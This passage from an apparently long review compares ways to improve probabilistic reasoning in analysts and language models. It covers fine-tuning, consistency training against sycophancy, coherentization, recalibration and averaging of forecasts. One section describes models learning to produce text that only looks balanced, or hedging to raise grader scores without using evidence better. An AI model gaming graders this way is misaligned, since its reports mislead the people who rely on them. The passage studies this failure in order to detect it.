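In the number game, training helped the models almost as much as the instruction did, although the smaller model's gain narrowly missed statistical significance. In the Blicket test, training gave the larger model about two thirds of the benefit it got from the instruction. The smaller model gained only two points, which could easily be chance.

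This contrast was greater with a stronger teacher. When Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B using the instruction, its success in the number game rose from 21% to 59%, but in the Blicket test it rose only from 32% to 38%, again within the range of chance. It seems to have learned mainly how to play the number game. Learning from Qwen3-32B without the instruction raised its success in that game to 44%, so much of the improvement there did not come from the instruction.

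Jhaveri and colleagues also used competition mathematics problems to test the models that had learned from their own responses, allowing up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, up from 33%, and 40% of those in a harder set called Beyond AIME, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, but neither change was statistically significant.

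The researchers are partly right to interpret the smaller model's gains as better self-correction. But the model was told each time that its answer was wrong, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that merely varied its answers more would do better, so the test cannot show that training helps a model notice its own mistakes, which an analyst would need most. It is also odd that the smaller model improved in mathematics but not in the Blicket test, which is much more like its training. Until someone repeats the mathematics result with more models, the larger model's gain in the Blicket test is better evidence of transfer.

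Training did little damage elsewhere. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.9%, and Qwen3-32B's barely changed.

### Training against stereotypes

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turns each of five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice into three written steps. In one exercise, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong and replaces it with a judgement based on evidence. In another, it takes the viewpoint of the person described. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-27B on about 500 examples of these steps. They also tested the steps as a checklist that the model applied to its own first answer.

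Training alone reduced bias only a little, and not on every test. The checklist worked much better. On its own, it ranked first for the two larger models, while the smallest model did best with both. Training did not reduce accuracy on science and common-sense questions. When the examples covered only gender, the method also reduced bias on other dimensions by up to 14.8%.

These results concern social stereotypes and may not apply to weighing evidence about a missile test. In two of the five benchmarks, the model chooses between a stereotyped sentence and an alternative, and an ideal model chooses each equally often, so picking at random would get a perfect score. But an analyst usually has evidence that favours one hypothesis, and treating both sides equally would be a mistake. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned only to produce answers that score well on these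 benchmarks.

### Consistency training

Training can also target sycophancy. In consistency training, a researcher asks a model a neutral question, saves the answer, and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. The method resembles distillation, except that the training prompts contain a harmful cue that the model should learn to ignore.

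James Chua and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Training against one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same cue, and by an average of 37% with other kinds. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that such training also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic.

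If a model answers a neutral prompt incorrectly, consistency training teaches it to give the same wrong answer when the prompt contains a cue that favors another answer. Some cues are also evidence, since a user who says "I think the answer is B" may be an expert with first-hand knowledge. Consistency training is therefore safest for cues that carry no information about the correct answer, such as the order of the options or the answer a minister hopes for.

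### General habits and familiar tests

Studies of people and of models both find some transfer, but the studies of people tested it between less similar tasks. The racing case given to the HEC students had little in common with the detective game except the underlying mistake. The Blicket test kept the number game's format of alternating guesses and tests, yet Qwen3-8B still failed to carry the habit over. The evidence for people is broader but less secure, because the widest transfer comes from one study without random assignment.

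Chua's figures show most clearly how quickly the benefit shrinks. The model lost most of its bias towards a cue it had trained on, and much less of its bias towards unfamiliar cues. The same may be true of other training for models. An agency should therefore include the kinds of problem it faces in the training examples, and keep some kinds back for testing.

People forget their training, and the effect of Morewedge's game on confirmation bias fell by almost half in eight weeks. A model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so the effect of its training cannot fade with time alone. But later fine-tuning for another purpose could weaken that effect, and a new model may need the training again.

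The case for training is also weaker for models than for people. Analysts resist checklists and forget them, but a developer can easily put an instruction in every prompt. In the Blicket test, Qwen3-32B did better with the instruction than with training, and using both was no better than the instruction alone (85% and 86%). Training makes most sense when nobody can predict which instruction a problem needs, or when users write their own prompts.

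### Learning to look balanced

Training can also teach a model to produce text that only looks like careful analysis. If a developer fine-tunes a model on examples that list three hypotheses, give arguments on both sides and end with a moderate probability, the model can learn to reproduce that pattern without letting the evidence affect its conclusion. Training a model to score well with a grader has the same weakness if the grader gives credit for including counterarguments. Intelligence agencies run a similar risk with people when they check whether a report considers alternatives but not whether its conclusions proved right.

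An average Brier score can miss the problem, even when models are tested on questions with known answers. For example, the first explanation that comes to mind might be right for 70 out of 100 questions. The table compares three models by the probability they give to that explanation.

| Model | When the explanation is right | When it is wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | .25 |
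| Has learned only to sound less sure | 70% | 70% | .21 |
| Has learned to use the evidence | 80% | 50% | .10 |

The second model's score improves even though it is no better at telling good explanations from bad ones. It was overconfident before, so any hedging would have raised its score. To detect this, the test should report results for the two kinds of question separately. A model that reasons better should lower its probability for the first explanation mainly when that explanation is wrong. If it lowers the probability equally in both cases, it has only become more cautious.

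Chang and colleagues report that the courses improved forecasters' calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. The courses also improved resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that do not. Hedging alone cannot improve resolution, which suggests that the forecasters learned more than to hedge.

Researchers could test a structured technique on models using pairs of cases that look alike at first but have different answers, such as the racing case and a version in which the team should race. They would train one copy of a model on responses written with the technique and another on equally long responses that the same teacher wrote without it. If the two copies write equally balanced reports but the first gets more of the pairs right, training on the technique has improved how it uses evidence.

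## Correcting and averaging estimates after they are made

Structured techniques and training both try to improve the reasoning behind an estimate. An agency can also correct the estimate afterwards without changing the reasoning. In the UK trial where ACH failed to make analysts more accurate, two arithmetical corrections to the same analysts' answers removed 61% of the error.

### Finding the nearest coherent probabilities

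Coherentization replaces a set of probabilities with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives four exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses probabilities of .5, .4, .3 and .2, which sum to 1.4. If $p_i$ are the analyst's figures, the method finds the figures $q_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}(q_i-p_i)^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{4} q_i = 1 \ \text{ and every } q_i \ge 0$$

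Because the changes are squared, one large change adds more to the distance than several small ones with the same total. The nearest coherent set is therefore .4, .3, .2 and .1, which removes the extra .4 by taking .1 from each figure. Dividing every figure by 1.4 would also give a coherent set (.36, .29, .21 and .14), but it would be slightly further from the original.

This correction reduces the total squared error whichever hypothesis is true. If the first is true, the total falls from .54 to .50, and if the last is true, it falls from 1.14 to 1.10. The error falls because the coherent sets form a region with no dents or holes, and the actual outcome (1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others) lies inside it. Moving a point from outside such a region to the nearest point in the region brings it closer to everything inside.

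The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so a single probability can still become less accurate. In the example, the true hypothesis loses .1 along with the others. The order of the hypotheses also stays the same, so coherentization cannot help an analyst who favours the wrong one. It can also unintentionally rule out a hypothesis that the analyst gave a 10% chance, as when probabilities of .8, .5, .1 and 0 become .65, .35, 0 and 0. An agency could prevent this by setting a minimum probability for every hypothesis still under consideration.

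### What the corrections did for the UK analysts

Mandel and colleagues applied the method to the probabilities that their 50 analysts had given the four tribes, then averaged the results.

| Estimates | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Original answers | .23 |
| After coherentization | .15 |
| After coherentization and averaging all 50 | .09 |

Coherentization alone reduced the error by 35%. Measured in standard deviations, it helped the ACH group about twice as much as the control group, because the ACH group's totals were further above 1.

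Much of this improvement came from pulling extreme estimates towards the middle. When the researchers applied both corrections to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of .135, lower than the average analyst's error even after coherentization.

The analysts' averages did reflect real knowledge, though. Their error of .09 is well below .135, and the ranking of the tribes moved steadily closer to the correct one as the researchers averaged larger groups. Averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking.

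Small groups achieved most of the reduction in error. Adding a second analyst reduced error significantly, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that did. The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent. Someone who answered 50% for all four tribes received 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent colleague. This weighting did slightly worse than counting everyone equally.

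All these figures come from one problem, so the gain could be much larger or smaller on another. A second experiment supports averaging but suggests that ACH can interfere with it. Karvetski and colleagues collected judgements before and after people used ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that averages of the earlier judgements were more accurate, and that their advantage grew with the size of the group. Individual accuracy was about the same. Averaging cancels mistakes only when they differ, so ACH probably led its users to make similar ones, such as counting the same evidence twice.

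### Recalibration

Coherentization needs nothing but the probabilities themselves, whereas recalibration needs a track record. It finds a consistent error in past forecasts and shifts new ones to compensate. One common formula raises the odds to a power $a$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is less than 1, they move towards it. With $a = 1.73$, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%.

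In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes reported that making intelligence analysts' underconfident forecasts more extreme removed much of the bias. But the same shift would make well-calibrated forecasts less accurate. If events that analysts call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, changing the forecast to 81% worsens the expected Brier score by about .01.

Averages may need stretching away from 50% even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each reads a different, independent report that raises the odds of an attack to 3 to 1. Each estimates a 75% chance, so their average is also 75%. But the two reports together raise the odds to 9 to 1, which is 90%. If both analysts had read the same report, 75% would be correct. How far to stretch the average therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

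### Why averaging works and where it stops

For any question, the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates:

$$(\bar p - o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

If two forecasters say 90% and 50% and the event happens, their squared errors are .01 and .25, which average .13. Their mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of .09, which is that average minus the variance of the two forecasts (.04). Because variance is never negative, the mean forecast's squared error can never exceed the average of the individual errors, though here it is much larger than the better forecaster's. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that this proof does not extend to averaging log-odds, a popular alternative.

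How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose $n$ estimates have errors with the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $r$ between every pair. The variance of their mean adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, then divides by $n^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right)$$

The table gives this variance as a share of $s^2$.

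| Estimates averaged | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | .50 | .80 |
| 3 | .33 | .73 |
| 10 | .10 | .64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | .60 |

Averaging ten estimates with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance by 90%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it cuts the variance by only 36%. That is a smaller reduction than averaging two independent estimates would give, and adding a thousand more estimates with the same correlation would barely increase it.

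The formula also leaves out any error that everyone makes in the same direction. If the estimates are 10 points too high on average, so is their mean. Averaging the US agencies' probabilities in 2002 would probably have done little to improve the estimate on Iraq, because their analysts shared mistaken assumptions.

### The same corrections applied to one model

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran the closest counterpart to the UK test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had GPT-5.1, a 2025 model with web search, forecast 1,587 questions published after its training data ended. For each question, they also generated several related ones, such as its opposite, and asked the model about each separately. They then compared ways of correcting the answers.

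| Correction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the related forecasts coherent | 4.0% worse |
| Move every forecast away from 50% (a = 1.73) | 1.7% worse |
| Move to the nearest coherent set | 2.8% better |
| Average ten runs on the same question | 6.6% better |
| Fine-tuned model that reads the forecasts and their reasoning | 9.3% better |

The first correction made the probabilities perfectly coherent but less accurate. Many sets of probabilities are coherent, and GPT-5.1 apparently produced less accurate ones than a simple geometric method did. For the second correction, the researchers took the value of $a$ from work on a different forecasting system, and the correction's failure illustrates the danger of reusing one system's recalibration setting on another.

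Yuan and colleagues warn that moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set can also do harm. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, and the nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it wrong, but the total squared error for the pair still falls from .04 to .025. This is a problem when only one of the two forecasts matters, as in this experiment, which scored only the original questions.

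The fine-tuned model gave the best result. A version trained without any reward for coherence still improved the Brier score by 9.7%, so the gain did not come from rewarding coherence. A version without access to GPT-5.1's reasoning improved the score by only 2.7%. The model had apparently learned from past outcomes which arguments were reliable, much as recalibration uses past outcomes to adjust probabilities. Its advantage over the average of ten runs was not statistically significant, and averaging needs no training.

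### How coherent models' probabilities are

Coherentization can help only to the extent that the original answers are incoherent, and models differ greatly in how incoherent their answers are. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. For example, a model might judge that a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and that its claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. Those answers imply a 70% chance that the claim is true (.6 × .9 + .4 × .4). Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the implied probability with the one the model gave when asked directly.

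The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models had larger gaps. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's changed direction when Potash reworded the questions, while Gemini's tended to persist. Averaging several wordings would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth (correlations of .40 to .62). This is partly automatic, because two very different answers to the same question cannot both be accurate. The gap is still useful as a warning, because an agency can calculate it immediately, before it learns what happened.

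*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence as the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting at a model's probabilities. In one case, a model put the probability of a stock's return falling in one range at .4000, in the next range at .3833 and in either at .8167. Someone who bought the first two bets and sold the third would gain .0334 whatever the stock did. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the money staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2.

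Irrelevant remarks, such as a user saying their "gut" put the probability at around 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B's estimates less coherent. Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The UK analysts, by contrast, wrote their four probabilities on the same page, and their totals still far exceeded 1.

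Asking for related probabilities together may also improve accuracy. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model gave more accurate probabilities for dice rolls when the prompt asked for an event and its opposite together. That prompt also told the model to reason first, so the pairing may not have caused the improvement. An agency could still start with one prompt that covers every hypothesis, since this takes little effort, and then use coherentization to check the result.

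### Correlated errors between models

Repeated runs of one model share that model's errors, so by the formula for averages, combining different models should help more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how independent different models' errors are. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was .77. With that correlation, averaging three models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% compared with using one.

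Spiro calls the three models a single oracle with noise, but the .77 figure exaggerates how similar their mistakes are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two perfect forecasters both gave a 70% chance to an event that then didn't happen, they would have identical "errors" of .7, although neither made a mistake. Part of the .77 therefore comes from chance, which no forecaster could avoid.

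*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does not have this problem. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so more often when they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both accurate overall. Better models may therefore disagree less, which would make averaging their answers less useful.

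Spiro's three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and their average would be about 11 points too high. Recalibration could remove this shared bias if the bias stayed stable across question sets. The formula with $a$ would not remove it, because it moves forecasts towards or away from 50% instead of lowering them all.

### Tests of mixed groups

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 questions, the best team took two forecasts from a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores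 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so another team might do best on new questions.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 1,121 pairs of models, leaving out the strongest model in each comparison. A plain average of the two models' forecasts did at least as well as either model alone in 66% of pairs, but it matched the strongest model in only 6%. When the researchers learned the weights from other questions, these figures rose to 96% and 28%. The learned weights did not have to sum to 1, so they could also correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought no consistent improvement, much as with the UK analysts.

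Averaging forecasts cannot add knowledge that the forecasters lack. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without web access about 94 events that happened after their training data ended. The plain average had a Brier score of .313, which is worse than the .25 from always answering 50%. Learned weights brought the score down to .241. Models whose errors differed from the rest got higher weights, rather than the most accurate models. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined estimate.

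Averaging can also be less accurate than relying on one very good forecaster. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested predictions about new business ventures, every larger group of models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, though nobody could have been sure beforehand which model would come first. Sometimes the best forecast comes from outside the group. On the 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), an optimised mixture of models scored .087 (lower is better), compared with .095 for the best single model and .076 for an external forecast. Combining the models with the external forecast lowered the score slightly, to .073.

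### When the human results should transfer

Coherentization cannot increase the total squared error of the probabilities assigned to a complete set of hypotheses, and a plain average cannot do worse than its members do on average. Both guarantees are mathematical, so they apply to a model's estimates as much as to an analyst's, but the size of the benefit can differ. The UK analysts gained a lot from coherentization because their probabilities added up to far more than 1. A strong model that sees all the hypotheses in one prompt may leave almost nothing to correct.

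Averaging should help most when the estimates come from models by different developers, or from runs that found different evidence. Two or three models will probably provide most of the gain. A recalibration formula should transfer only if the new forecaster has the same bias as the old one, so an agency would have to re-estimate it for each new model, using questions whose answers are now known.

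All these corrections require numerical estimates, because "unlikely" and "even chance" can't be averaged until someone assigns them numbers. Models readily give numerical probabilities, so the corrections are easier to apply to their estimates than to those of analysts who prefer words.

None of the corrections can supply a missing hypothesis, and coherentization can make the omission worse. Suppose an analyst gives three explanations probabilities of .3, .2 and .1 because none of them seems convincing. Forcing the figures to sum to 1 raises them to .43, .33 and .23. If a fourth, unlisted explanation is true, the total squared error rises from .14 to .35. The guarantee does not apply here because the three hypotheses were not exhaustive. Adding "none of these" to the list would keep the analyst's doubt visible. Collecting hypotheses from several analysts or models before estimating probabilities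 would make the list more likely to include the true explanation.
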